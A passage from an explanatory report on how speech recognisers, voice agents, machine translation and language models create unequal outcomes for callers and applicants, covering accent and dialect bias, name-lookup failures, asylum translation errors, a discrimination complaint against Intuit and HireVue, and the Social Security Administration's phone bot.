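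A speaker's accent may affect a model's answer even when the model gets the words right. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to three speech models in six cloned accents. Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed every accent with a word error rate below 10 percent. Eighteen people compared written answers from all three models without knowing which accent had prompted them. They rated the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents as significantly less helpful than those to US accents. The less helpful answers tended to be short and generic but still polite.

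The third model, LFM2-Audio, often failed to transcribe the audio it was given, and its answers were among those rated. These failures do not easily explain the ratings, because the model had the most trouble with Indian English, and the raters liked the answers to Indian English best. A bigger weakness is that each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the models may have reacted to something about those voices other than accent. An automated judge that scored all 2,880 answers on a scale of one to five found no significant effect of accent. If the effect is real, a caller could get vaguer advice about a benefit than someone with a different accent who asked in the same words, and a check of the transcripts would find nothing wrong.

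### Callers with speech disabilities

Ray and colleagues warn that voice agents may also fail people with speech impediments, but none of their simulated callers had one. Their measurements suggest that the trouble would start with turn-taking. With all three difficulties added, xAI's agent interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns, Google's 21 times and OpenAI's 14 times. Google's agent failed to respond to nearly a third of turns.

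The callers in that test had fluent synthetic voices and were more patient than real people. Someone who stutters would give an agent many more chances to interrupt. OpenAI's agent interrupted least often but responded to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and aside, which could be a problem for a caller who makes involuntary sounds.

Word error rates for people with stuttering or dysarthria cannot be converted into task completion rates, because an agent that asks good follow-up questions might complete a task despite a poor transcript, while another might fail after mishearing one digit. Typed chat avoids speech recognition, but it helps people with aphasia less because aphasia usually affects writing as well as speech.

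### When the name does not match

The identity check was the main bottleneck in the failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and could do nothing else without a match.

Even a perfect transcript does not guarantee that an agent will perform equally well in every language. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls with the same underlying tasks in English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Native speakers reviewed the callers' language and voices. Average task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 14.7 points lower than English in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin.

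Those averages cover five agent set-ups from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Without xAI's Grok, which varied less between languages, the losses were 18.8 points for Korean and 9.5 for Mandarin.

Much of the loss came from looking up the caller's name. In the OpenAI and Google set-ups, the lookup succeeded in 81 to 85 percent of English calls, 60 to 74 percent of Mandarin calls and 26 to 56 percent of Korean calls. Suppose a caller gives her name as Kim Minji. Korean puts the family name first, so Kim is her family name and Minji her given name. The failure then goes like this:

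1. The agent transcribes "Kim Minji" correctly.
2. The lookup tool has one field for the first name and one for the last name. The agent enters "Kim" as the first name and "Minji" as the last.
3. The database has her as first name Minji, last name Kim. The tool requires an exact match and finds nobody.
4. The agent asks her to spell her name. She does, and every letter is right, but the agent enters the names in the same order again.
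5. Without an account, the agent cannot look up her order or change it.

Spelling names out helped on the Social Security Administration's wage line, but it doesn't help here because the letters were already clear. A service could avoid this failure by asking for the family name and the given name separately, or by looking up both orders.

Writing systems also cause mismatches. Mandarin callers may explain which Chinese characters their name uses, but this does not help if the database stores names in the Latin alphabet. On 30 retail tasks, storing names in Chinese characters raised the completion rate of OpenAI's agent from 36.7 to 53.3 percent but did not change the rate for Google's agent. Storing Hindi names in their own script lowered the rate for OpenAI's agent from 63.3 to 36.7 percent. Thirty tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but a service should not assume that a fix for one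 language will work for another.

Identifying callers by phone number is not an obvious solution either. On the telecom tasks in Korean, the completion rate was 35.2 percent with a phone number and 32.0 percent with a name and date of birth. In Mandarin, the rate was lower with a phone number, at 33.6 percent compared with 40.8 percent. The two methods were used for different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

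Besides having difficulty with the name lookup, voice agents answered late, failed to answer or kept talking over the caller in 46.3 percent of Korean calls, compared with 27.8 percent of English ones. They also interrupted more often in Mandarin. Text agents completed 82.0 percent of the same tasks in Korean, compared with 40.9 percent for voice agents. The text and voice agents used different models, so speech may not explain the whole gap, but Korean itself was clearly no obstacle to completing the tasks.

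Grok had the highest completion rate in every language, averaging 75.1 percent. Its calls averaged 24.7 minutes, compared with 12 to 14 minutes for the others, which matters to a caller who pays by the minute or is on a work break.

Several of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and the callers were again simulated. A real Ms Kim might realise what had gone wrong and say which name was which, or she might assume the service had no record of her and hang up.

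## How a front-end error changes the decision

The voice agent in the Korean example transcribed Ms Kim's name correctly but couldn't find her account. Another service might mistranscribe half her sentence and still put her through to the right department. An accuracy gap between two groups at the front end can therefore grow, shrink or disappear before the decision, depending on how the rest of the pipeline handles the errors.

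### When every field must be right

Suppose a benefits office takes applications by phone, and software fills in ten fields, such as the caller's name, date of birth, address and monthly wage. The office sends back any application with a wrong entry. The software gets each field right 98 percent of the time for group A and 95 percent of the time for group B. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the share of completely correct records is:

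complete records = pⁿ

If each field is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n fields in a record are correct with probability pⁿ. With ten fields per record, 98 percent accuracy per field leaves 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, of group A's records fully correct. For group B, 95 percent accuracy leaves 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. The gap between the groups grows from 3 points in accuracy per field to 22 points in fully correct records.

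| Fields that must be right | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 31 points |
| 100 | 13% | under 1% | 13 points |

The gap peaks at about 33 percentage points at 30 fields. With more fields it narrows, but only because hardly anyone in either group gets a correct record.

Real errors are seldom independent, because a bad phone line or a strong accent can spoil several fields in the same call. If every call with an error had all ten fields wrong, 98 percent of group A's records and 95 percent of group B's would be complete, and the gap would stay at 3 points. If no call had more than one error, the shares would be 80 and 50 percent, a gap of 30 points. With the same accuracy per field, the gap could be anywhere between 3 and 30 points, so an office has to count complete records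 to know its own gap.

### When the gist is enough, or the caller confirms each fact

Software can send a call to the right department with only a rough idea of what the call is about. Suppose a caller says "wages", "job" and "payslip", and any one of these words is enough to route the call correctly. With the same accuracies and independent errors, the software misses all three in about one call in 125,000 for group A (0.02³) and one in 8,000 for group B (0.05³). Group B's failure rate is about 16 times as high, but failures would be rare in both groups.

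Confirmation can help almost as much when a record must be exact. If the line reads each field back and callers correct nine errors in ten, 98 percent of group A's ten-field records and 95 percent of group B's are right, which brings the gap back to about 3 points. This works only if the software recognizes both groups' corrections equally well. If group B's callers can correct only six errors in ten because the software also misrecognizes their corrections, 82 percent of their records are right and the gap is 16 points.

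The effect of an error also depends on the decision rule. An SSI payment goes down as wages go up, so a $35 error in a reported wage usually changes the payment. If a programme instead admits everyone who earns less than a fixed limit, the same error makes no difference to anyone whose income is more than $35 from the limit, but someone just below it can lose the whole benefit.

### When a missing fact counts as a "no"

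Software can also lose a fact. Suppose an application asks about childcare costs, which reduce the income the office counts. If the recogniser drops that part of the answer and the database treats an empty field as "no", the applicant loses the deduction. A missing expense always counts against the applicant, whereas a misheard wage can be too high or too low, so wage errors partly cancel out across a group, though not for any one person. If a clerk asked the question directly, the clerk may also think the applicant refused to answer.

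Documented examples are scarce. Ariel Koren, the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, about attorneys who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse. Their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. Koren did not say whether the missing detail affected the outcome of the woman's case.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* for a deaf employee of the software company Intuit, identified only as D.K. She answered customers' questions about tax software by phone, and Intuit used AI to measure how closely staff followed a script on these calls. According to the complaint, the software did not recognise all her words because of her deaf accent, and wrongly recorded her as departing from the script. Her supervisors told her they could do nothing about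 the score, and moved her from phone calls to typed chat although customers had rated her highly. Intuit rejects the allegations, and no agency or court has ruled on them.

### When a contradiction looks like a lie

Asylum officials and judges compare what a person says at different stages of a claim, and a contradiction can make an honest applicant look dishonest. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. In her first interviews, she said she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people with her. A US court denied her claim because the two accounts did not match.

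In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement. The translated sentence was presumably good English, so the judge would have seen no sign of the error in it.

The case is plausible, but the public evidence is thin. The account comes from the translator, and Rest of World does not name the tool or quote the original sentence or the court's decision. Without the decision, outsiders cannot check how much weight the judge gave the discrepancy. PBS's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) features an anonymous translator who tells nearly the same story, but in that version the original language is Dari, not Pashto, and the case is recent. It may be a second case, or the same one with a detail wrong. A later commentary from the Lowy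 Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats the story but adds no evidence.

Context also describes the case of a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who was in immigration detention in California. He cannot read, so he prepared his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. The names of his city and state came out wrong, and some sentences were reversed. Samara Zuza, who later translated for him, thinks these mistakes are why his first attempts to get released were rejected. Context gives no official reason for the rejections.

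Nobody knows how common such cases are. Koren told Context that one translator had seen problems from machine translation in 40 percent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. Rest of World quotes another member of the group, Muhammed Yaseen, who expected at least 40 percent of asylum decisions to be wrong if Afghan applicants relied on machines. A translation problem does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, and neither figure comes from a published count. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank, said it was unclear how widely the US immigration system used such tools. Google told Context that it rigorously trained and tested its translation tool in all 133 languages it then covered.

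A judge who doesn't know about the translation software can badly misjudge whether an account is true. Suppose that 60 percent of false accounts contradict themselves and only 5 percent of true ones do. A contradiction is then 12 times as likely in a false account as in a true one, which makes it strong evidence of lying. Now suppose that machine translation introduces a contradiction into 30 percent of all accounts, true or false. Then 72 percent of false accounts and 33.5 percent of true ones contain at least one contradiction, so a contradiction is only about twice as likely in a false account. A judge who still treats it as strong evidence will disbelieve many honest people, most of them speakers of the languages that the software translates worst.

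### When bad subtitles make the speaker look bad

A reader may also take a garbled transcript as a sign that the speaker is confused or incompetent. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) tested this with 207 people in the United States. Each watched two one-minute clips from talks by South Asian entrepreneurs, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones. Some participants heard both speakers with an American accent, and the others heard both with an Indian accent. AI voices were used to change the accent while keeping the face, gestures and words the same.

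The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services on these clips, with an average word error rate of 31 percent. Viewers rated the speakers and the content on a scale from one to five:

| What viewers rated | Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |
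| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Viewers found the same speaker less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were bad. They could hear him throughout, so they had some chance to notice that the software had made the mistakes. A clerk who has only a transcript can't compare it with the speech and may judge the speaker more harshly, although the experiment did not test this.

The researchers had expected speakers with an Indian accent to get lower ratings, but they found no significant effect of accent. They also found no sign that bad subtitles lowered ratings more for one accent than for the other. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the penalty for bad subtitles could differ between the accents by about 0.24 points in either direction, which is about half of the penalty itself. The accents may also have been too alike to reveal a difference, because the software applied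 an American voice to speech that was originally Indian-accented, and listeners in a preliminary test heard only a small difference.

Even if viewers penalise every accent equally for bad subtitles, the result can be unequal, because speech recognisers produce more bad subtitles for some accents. The experiment used the same faulty subtitles for both accents, but in practice a speaker with an Indian accent would often get worse subtitles than one with an American accent. Kadoma and colleagues cite a 2024 study of video job interviews in which speech recognisers made more errors for applicants with non-standard accents.

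The experiment compared perfect subtitles with very bad ones, so it doesn't show how much a few extra errors would matter. Its result also conflicts with an earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2024), which found that subtitle errors did not affect how viewers perceived the speaker. That study used different speakers for each accent, so differences in looks or delivery could have hidden an effect. The newer experiment is better designed, but one experiment with four clips does not settle the disagreement.

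### The Intuit and HireVue complaint

D.K., the deaf employee in the ACLU's complaint, belongs to the Pawnee, a Native American nation. By 2024 she had worked five tax seasons at Intuit, received a bonus each year and led a team of about 400 tax associates. With her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit then asked her to complete a recorded video interview on a platform from HireVue, which sells hiring software.

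D.K. asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken instructions and questions. The complaint alleges that Intuit told her to use HireVue's own subtitles instead, but that she found no such option when the interview began. She had to rely on Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. About a dozen of the questions required video answers.

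In August 2024 she received an automated rejection. An email the following month advised her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening". The ACLU argues this advice shows that her disability counted against her.

Speech recognition errors in the captions could have led D.K. to answer a different question from the one in the recording. If HireVue's software transcribed and scored her answers, errors in the transcript could also have led to a low score. The complaint cites a study in which speech recognisers got about half the words spoken by deaf and hard-of-hearing people wrong, so a score based on a transcript with that many errors would be a poor measure of her knowledge of tax or management.

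HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. An Intuit spokesperson also called the allegations meritless and said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored a bad transcript of D.K.'s answers. That would remove the most direct link between speech recognition and the rejection, but it would not settle whether she could understand the questions. The evidence that software judged her is indirect. D.K. inferred from the feedback email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's automated analysis had produced it. The complaint includes no transcript or score, and says that Intuit has given her only a few documents from her personnel file.

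The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, her lawyers' page on the case, lists these filings but no outcome, and no ruling, settlement or lawsuit appears to have followed. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another seller of hiring tests, Criteria Corporation. That complaint is mainly about an emotional intelligence test, but it also raises concerns that AI video interviews may work less well for disabled people and people with accents.

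### Why perfect transcription is not enough

Suppose a speech recogniser correctly transcribes every word an applicant says, including the habitual "be" in "she be working Saturdays". A language model that then assesses the applicant from the transcript may judge her by her dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear speech in two dialects and rate the speakers. The researchers gave 12 language models texts in AAE and standard English, many of them matched in meaning, and asked the models about the writers. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version had "I am". The texts did not mention race.

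The models associated AAE with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. The jobs they linked least to AAE, such as professor and economist, required a university degree. In an invented murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statement was in AAE. Yet when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about race more favourable without removing the prejudice against the dialect. The models responded differently to Appalachian English and to text with random errors than to AAE, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the result.

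Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short self-introductions in both dialects. When asked whether the person was hireable, all 19 answered "yes" less often for the AAE versions, by an average of 30.5 percentage points.

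When Törnberg instead changed only the name in texts written in standard English, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than those with white names, by an average of 3.1 points. An employer that tested its software only by swapping names could therefore conclude that the software favoured Black applicants. The size of the dialect gap is less certain than its direction, because Törnberg used only 15 introductions and systematically inserted AAE features that real applicants might use less often.

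Evidence from housing is weaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, a study from September 2026, gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English. The researchers measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady" as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Their score compares the probability of a word after the dialect version with its probability after the standard American one:

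q = log P(word | dialect) − log P(word | standard American English)

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. For unfavourable words, the average score was +0.154 for AAE, which makes such a word about 17 percent more likely (e^0.154 = 1.17), and +0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin, which makes it about 13 percent more likely. The average for Nigerian Standard English was negative, which means unfavourable words were less likely, so the models were not biased against Nigerian speakers in general.

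These effects are small. In Abdullah and Orji's comparison, dialect shifted the probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as a trivial difference, such as liking red or liking blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made favourable words more likely, and it raised "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The AAE result is more convincing because unfavourable words became more likely and favourable ones less likely in all three housing situations. But the study measured word probabilities, which Abdullah and Orji acknowledge do not establish real-world harm.

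The problem may be worse when a model compares applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate about 2,000 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English (AAE). The models rated the AAE tweets more negatively, and the gap grew when the models saw both versions together. Training a model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap on some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably help with side-by-side ratings. The prejudice also extends beyond American dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associate German dialect speakers with being uneducated.

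More faithful transcription could therefore make this problem worse by giving the model more evidence of the speaker's dialect. A recogniser that rewrites everything in standard English would hide the dialect, but it would also lose the habitual "be", which shows that the job is regular. A service can avoid this trade-off when its decision depends on a few facts. For example, the rule that sets an SSI payment uses the $415, not the caller's wording. Job interviews and asylum statements are harder because the decision-maker has to assess the whole account.

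### From the error to a real decision

Hardly any study follows a front-end error through to a real decision. Research on recognisers and translators usually examines only the text they produce. The retail-agent experiment with AAE speakers went further than that, tracing real people's messages to the final state of a database, but the orders were invented. Kadoma and colleagues measured the effect on ratings, but nobody in their experiment lost a job or a benefit. Research on dialect prejudice starts from correct text, so it leaves out recognition errors. Abdullah and Orji cite a review that found only a weak correlation between biased word probabilities and bias in actual applications.

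The asylum cases and D.K.'s complaint instead begin with real refusals, but the public record lacks the documents needed to trace them to a software error. Such cases also come to light only if someone notices a mistake. The Afghan woman had a translator who could read both versions of her statement, but an applicant without one might know only that the court had rejected her claim.

To find out how often front-end errors change decisions, a researcher would need the original recording or text, the machine's version and the decision for a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. Staff could then correct the machine's version and decide each case again without seeing the first result. They would also have to decide some unchanged cases twice, because two officials can disagree even when the file is the same.

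## Who is sent to the machine

A front-end error can only harm people whose requests go through the front end. Groups differ in their exposure for several reasons, few of which relate to the machine's accuracy.

Translation is the simplest case. At a clinic that uses translation software, English-speaking patients never need it, while Somali-speaking patients may need it at every visit. All of the software's mistakes fall on people who need a translation. The clinic can't spread those mistakes more evenly, so it can only reduce them or provide more interpreters.

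*We All Hate AI*, an opinion piece in The Nation, argues that governments automate programmes for poor people to cut costs. One of its examples is Michigan, which was short of money in 2013 when it introduced software to find fraud in unemployment insurance. Over two years the software accused more than 60,000 people, and the state's auditor general later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. The software judged claims rather than taking them in, but automating a phone line offers the same savings. Agencies also don't risk losing people to a competitor, as companies with annoying bots do, because someone on SSI has no other office to go to.

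The Nation also calls the human touch "a luxury good", but its evidence for this is weaker. Its examples are fashion brands such as Hermès and Chanel that advertise illustrations drawn by people, and these don't show whose calls are answered by a person. Airlines and banks use bots too, and many of their customers are well off. Richer people may well be able to pay for a named adviser while everyone else gets a chatbot, but the article gives no figures on this.

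People also need time, transport and equipment to avoid the machine. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) interviewed 52 attorneys and benefits specialists who help people claim US disability benefits. Many of their clients have prepaid phones with too few minutes for a long hold, and many lack the email address that an online Social Security account requires. One attorney spent 40 minutes trying and failing to help an older man show his ID to the website's camera. People who can't use the website are more likely to end up on the phone with the bot, which has to recognise their speech.

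Going in person can be harder still. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town who needed to change her bank details in 2025. She could not reach anyone by phone, and the website locked her out after failing to recognise her middle initial. The field office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. Her payments had stopped, and it took a US senator's office to fix the problem.

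### The 92 million figure

The best-known estimate of poor people's exposure comes from *Inescapable AI* (2024), by TechTonic Justice, a non-profit that tracks technologies it considers harmful to low-income communities. The report concludes that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the US states have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI. The 92 million figure includes everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line.

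To get there, TechTonic Justice went through twelve areas of life and counted the low-income people in each whom AI could affect. These are some of its counts:

| Area | Low-income people counted |
|---|---|
| Medicaid (public health insurance) | 73 million |
| Food benefits | 42 million |
| Renting a home | 39.8 million |
| Work | 32.4 million |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million |
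| Translation in public offices, hospitals and courts | 5 million |

The twelve counts add up to about 266 million, nearly three times the number of low-income people, which means many people must appear in several of them.

The 92 million is better read as the number of people exposed to AI systems than as the number whom a machine has judged. Someone on Medicaid counts if AI plays a part in enrolment, in assessing home care or in approving treatment. The Social Security count includes uses that were only planned. TechTonic Justice says it uses a broad definition of AI, and it traces the technology back to decades of older automation. Most of the counts concern decisions, and only the translation count is mainly about AI intermediaries.

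The figure also doesn't show that richer people are less exposed, because nobody made the same count for them. Insurers, landlords and employers use this kind of software on people with higher incomes too, so the same method might also give a figure close to 100 percent for them. Poor people may still encounter more of these systems at once. The counts average almost three areas per low-income person, but there is no equivalent number for anyone else.

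No published study appears to have directly compared how often machines handle similar requests from richer and poorer people without human involvement. The case for unequal exposure is very strong for translation, where it follows from the software's purpose, but elsewhere it rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

### The Social Security phone bot

The Social Security Administration put an AI bot on its national phone line in April 2025 to ask callers what they need and try to answer. It has answers to 74 common questions (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). AARP describes it as generative AI, but an agency spokesman told the news site Nextgov/FCW that it matches the caller's words to a set question and does not write the answer itself (Government Executive, *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI*). The spokesman's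 account fits what callers describe. A bot like this is unlikely to invent a rule, but it can match the caller's words to the wrong question and give a correct answer to that question instead.

Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that when one caller asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. She also said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP made about 25 test calls, and on some of them the bot confused retirement benefits with SSI. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before letting callers use it.

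The bot's share of calls is harder to establish than it sounds. The published figures cover all automated service, including older menu options such as ordering a replacement Medicare card. The Social Security Administration's own table compares the same seven months, October to April, over three years:

| October to April | Calls to the national line | Handled by automation | Handled by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
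| 2023–24 | 48.2 million | 6.7 million (14%) | 16.3 million (34%) |
| 2024–25 | 58.8 million | 24.7 million (42%) | 17.5 million (30%) |
| 2025–26 | 48.3 million | 13.2 million (27%) | 22.9 million (47%) |

The middle row almost certainly overstates automation. Until April 2025 the agency counted every automated response, so a caller who asked the system two things counted twice. This double counting also affects the Inspector General's figure of 37 percent for the whole fiscal year (October to September). The Inspector General also reports a rise from about 300,000 automated calls a month in fiscal 2024 to 2.9 million in 2025, but the agency's table implies nearly a million a month for fiscal 2024, so the tenfold rise is doubtful. A doubling between the first and last rows is more plausible.

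The Social Security Administration says automation handled 40 percent of calls to its national line in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In the last row of the table, automation handled 27 percent of all calls but 37 percent of those that got any service, so the agency's 40 percent figure may leave out people who hung up.

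Automation has also spread to the local field offices, which disability claimants often need because staff there work on their cases. From October 2025 to April 2026, it handled 5.7 million of the 17.5 million field-office calls that got any service. Two years earlier, it had handled none, and field-office staff have since come to answer 20 percent fewer calls. Across both kinds of line, automation's share of calls grew, but the number answered by staff also rose, from 31.0 million to 34.7 million.

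### How long callers wait for a person

The agency's headline figure is the average speed of answer, which was 15.9 minutes in fiscal 2025. Callers who waited on the line for a person actually held for 59 minutes on average, as Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* points out. The difference arises because the agency lets callers hang up and wait for a callback, and counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people on hold and made 23.8 million callbacks, so the average comes out roughly like this:

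(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 0 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million ≈ 17 minutes

The average callback came after 109 minutes. Replacing the zero with 109 gives an average wait of about 95 minutes to speak to anyone. Waiting for a callback is much less of a burden than listening to hold music, and several of the specialists Savin and colleagues interviewed welcomed the option. But it suits people who have their own phone and can answer it at work. The system stops calling after three unanswered attempts, and the agency cancels any callbacks that staff have not made by the end of the day.

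Waits have since fallen a lot. By September 2025, callers who held waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about an hour. In August 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July and 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, with no busy signals in the last six months of that year. These averages still count callbacks as zero-minute waits. Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, confirmed this at a June 2026 hearing but said callbacks generally come within 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. Even if every callback took 30 minutes, that would be far less than 109 minutes.

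Some of this improvement has reached Alaska. The agency says new phone technology nearly doubled the share of calls answered at its field offices there, and it has sent mobile teams to remote areas (Newsroom America, *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska*, 2026). Someone in Dolores Taylor's position would now have a better chance of getting through.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the bot. In July 2025 the agency moved about 1,000 field-office employees to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes that month. By then the bot had been running for about three months. But automation must have helped somewhat, because staff would have had 58 percent more calls to answer if they had also taken all 13.2 million automated calls in the last row of the table.

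### Getting past the bot

Every caller to the national line starts with the bot, but exposure becomes unequal because some callers can get past it to a person and others can't. AARP advises people to say "agent". Savin and colleagues report that many specialists soon learned which word to repeat until a person answered. Someone who calls once a year may not know to do this.

The caller also needs a voice that the software recognises. Elaine, a benefits specialist, told Savin and colleagues about a man with a speech disability who came to her office for help because the bot could not recognise his speech. Suppose the software recognises "agent" 95 percent of the time for most callers and 70 percent of the time for callers with a certain speech disability. If each attempt is independent, both of a caller's first two attempts fail for 0.25 percent of the first group (0.05²) and 9 percent of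 the second (0.3²), a rate 36 times as high. A higher error rate can therefore cause higher exposure, because callers whose speech the software often fails to recognise have more trouble getting past it.

Some callers have trouble for other reasons. Dama said that many of her organisation's clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask. The bot hung up on others because it treated their question as answered.

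Reaching a person did not always solve a caller's problem in 2025. The phone system sent calls from busy field offices to quieter ones, where staff often could not see the whole file. One specialist said callers could now reach a human fairly easily, but "they just can't help you". The agency later changed its software, which should let every office open and amend any claim, though informal reports to the researchers suggested that some barriers remained.

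In a statement to Nextgov/FCW for *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find*, the agency called the interview study "biased" and pointed to faster decisions on disability claims. Savin and colleagues interviewed representatives, who mostly see cases that have become difficult. The interviews took place between July and September 2025, before much of the improvement in waiting times. But the representatives worked for 32 organisations across the country and described similar problems with the bot. Their accounts are good evidence that the problems were real and widespread, but don't show how often they occurred.

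Faster answers don't show that the bot serves all callers equally well, because no published figures break down its errors by accent, language, disability or any other group. Even the overall success rate is unknown. In the agency's survey, 87 percent of respondents said their first contact had resolved the problem, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take part. The agency counts a call as handled by automation if the caller gets a response and never goes through to staff, which would include the caller who heard about railroad pensions if he then hung up.

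### The alternative may be nothing

The strongest argument for AI intermediaries is that many people would otherwise get no help. About 25 million calls to the Social Security line in fiscal 2025, more than a quarter of the total, ended without any service. Staff answer the national line on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., while the automated services generally run day and night. Someone who works through those hours and can't take a call on the job may be able to reach only the bot.

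One study found that only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Even if the usual share is several times higher, most of these patients must choose between software translation and instructions in English. A hospital that bans imperfect machine translation without paying for translators protects them from the software's mistakes but leaves them unable to read when to take their medicine.

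Replacing staff with a machine can improve service for one group and worsen it for another, depending on how well people were served before. Suppose that staff handle 95 percent of requests correctly, and that a bot handles 80 percent correctly for group A and 60 percent for group B. If a quarter of callers give up while queuing for staff, staff correctly serve 71 percent of all callers (0.75 × 0.95), which is worse than the bot for group A but better for group B.

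| Without the bot, callers get | Correct service without the bot | Effect of the bot on group A | Effect of the bot on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at once | 95% | 15 points worse | 35 points worse |
| A person after a long queue | 71% | 9 points better | 11 points worse |
| Nothing | 0% | 80 points better | 60 points better |

In the middle row, the same bot helps one group and harms the other. An office that looks only at its overall average could easily miss this if the groups are of very different sizes. Giving callers a real choice between the bot and the queue would avoid most of the harm, provided that callers in group B can make themselves understood when they ask for a person.

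The bottom row is too generous to the machine, because a wrong answer can be worse than none. If a correct answer does an amount of good and a wrong one does an amount of harm, using the machine beats having nothing only when:

chance of a correct answer × good > chance of a wrong answer × harm

If a correct answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, a machine that is right 60 percent of the time is worth having. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the machine has to be right more than 83 percent of the time. The harm can range from a wasted bus ride when office hours are wrong to a child in hospital when a dose is wrong. A patient who can't read instructions in English knows she can't and may ask somebody for help, but a fluent mistranslation gives her no reason to ask.

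People also disagree about whether it is fair to compare the bot with the queue, since the service partly controls the queue's length. The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025, and the whole agency had 15 percent fewer permanent staff in April 2026 than two years earlier. Cutting staff makes the queue longer, which makes the bot look better even if it hasn't improved. But long waits were already a problem well before the bot or the cuts. The average wait for an answer peaked at about 42 minutes in November 2023.

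For someone who phones tonight, with the staffing already set, the bot may well be better than waiting until morning. But an official planning next year's budget can change the staffing, and should compare the bot with the people they could hire for the same money.

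## Fairness measures for a chain of steps

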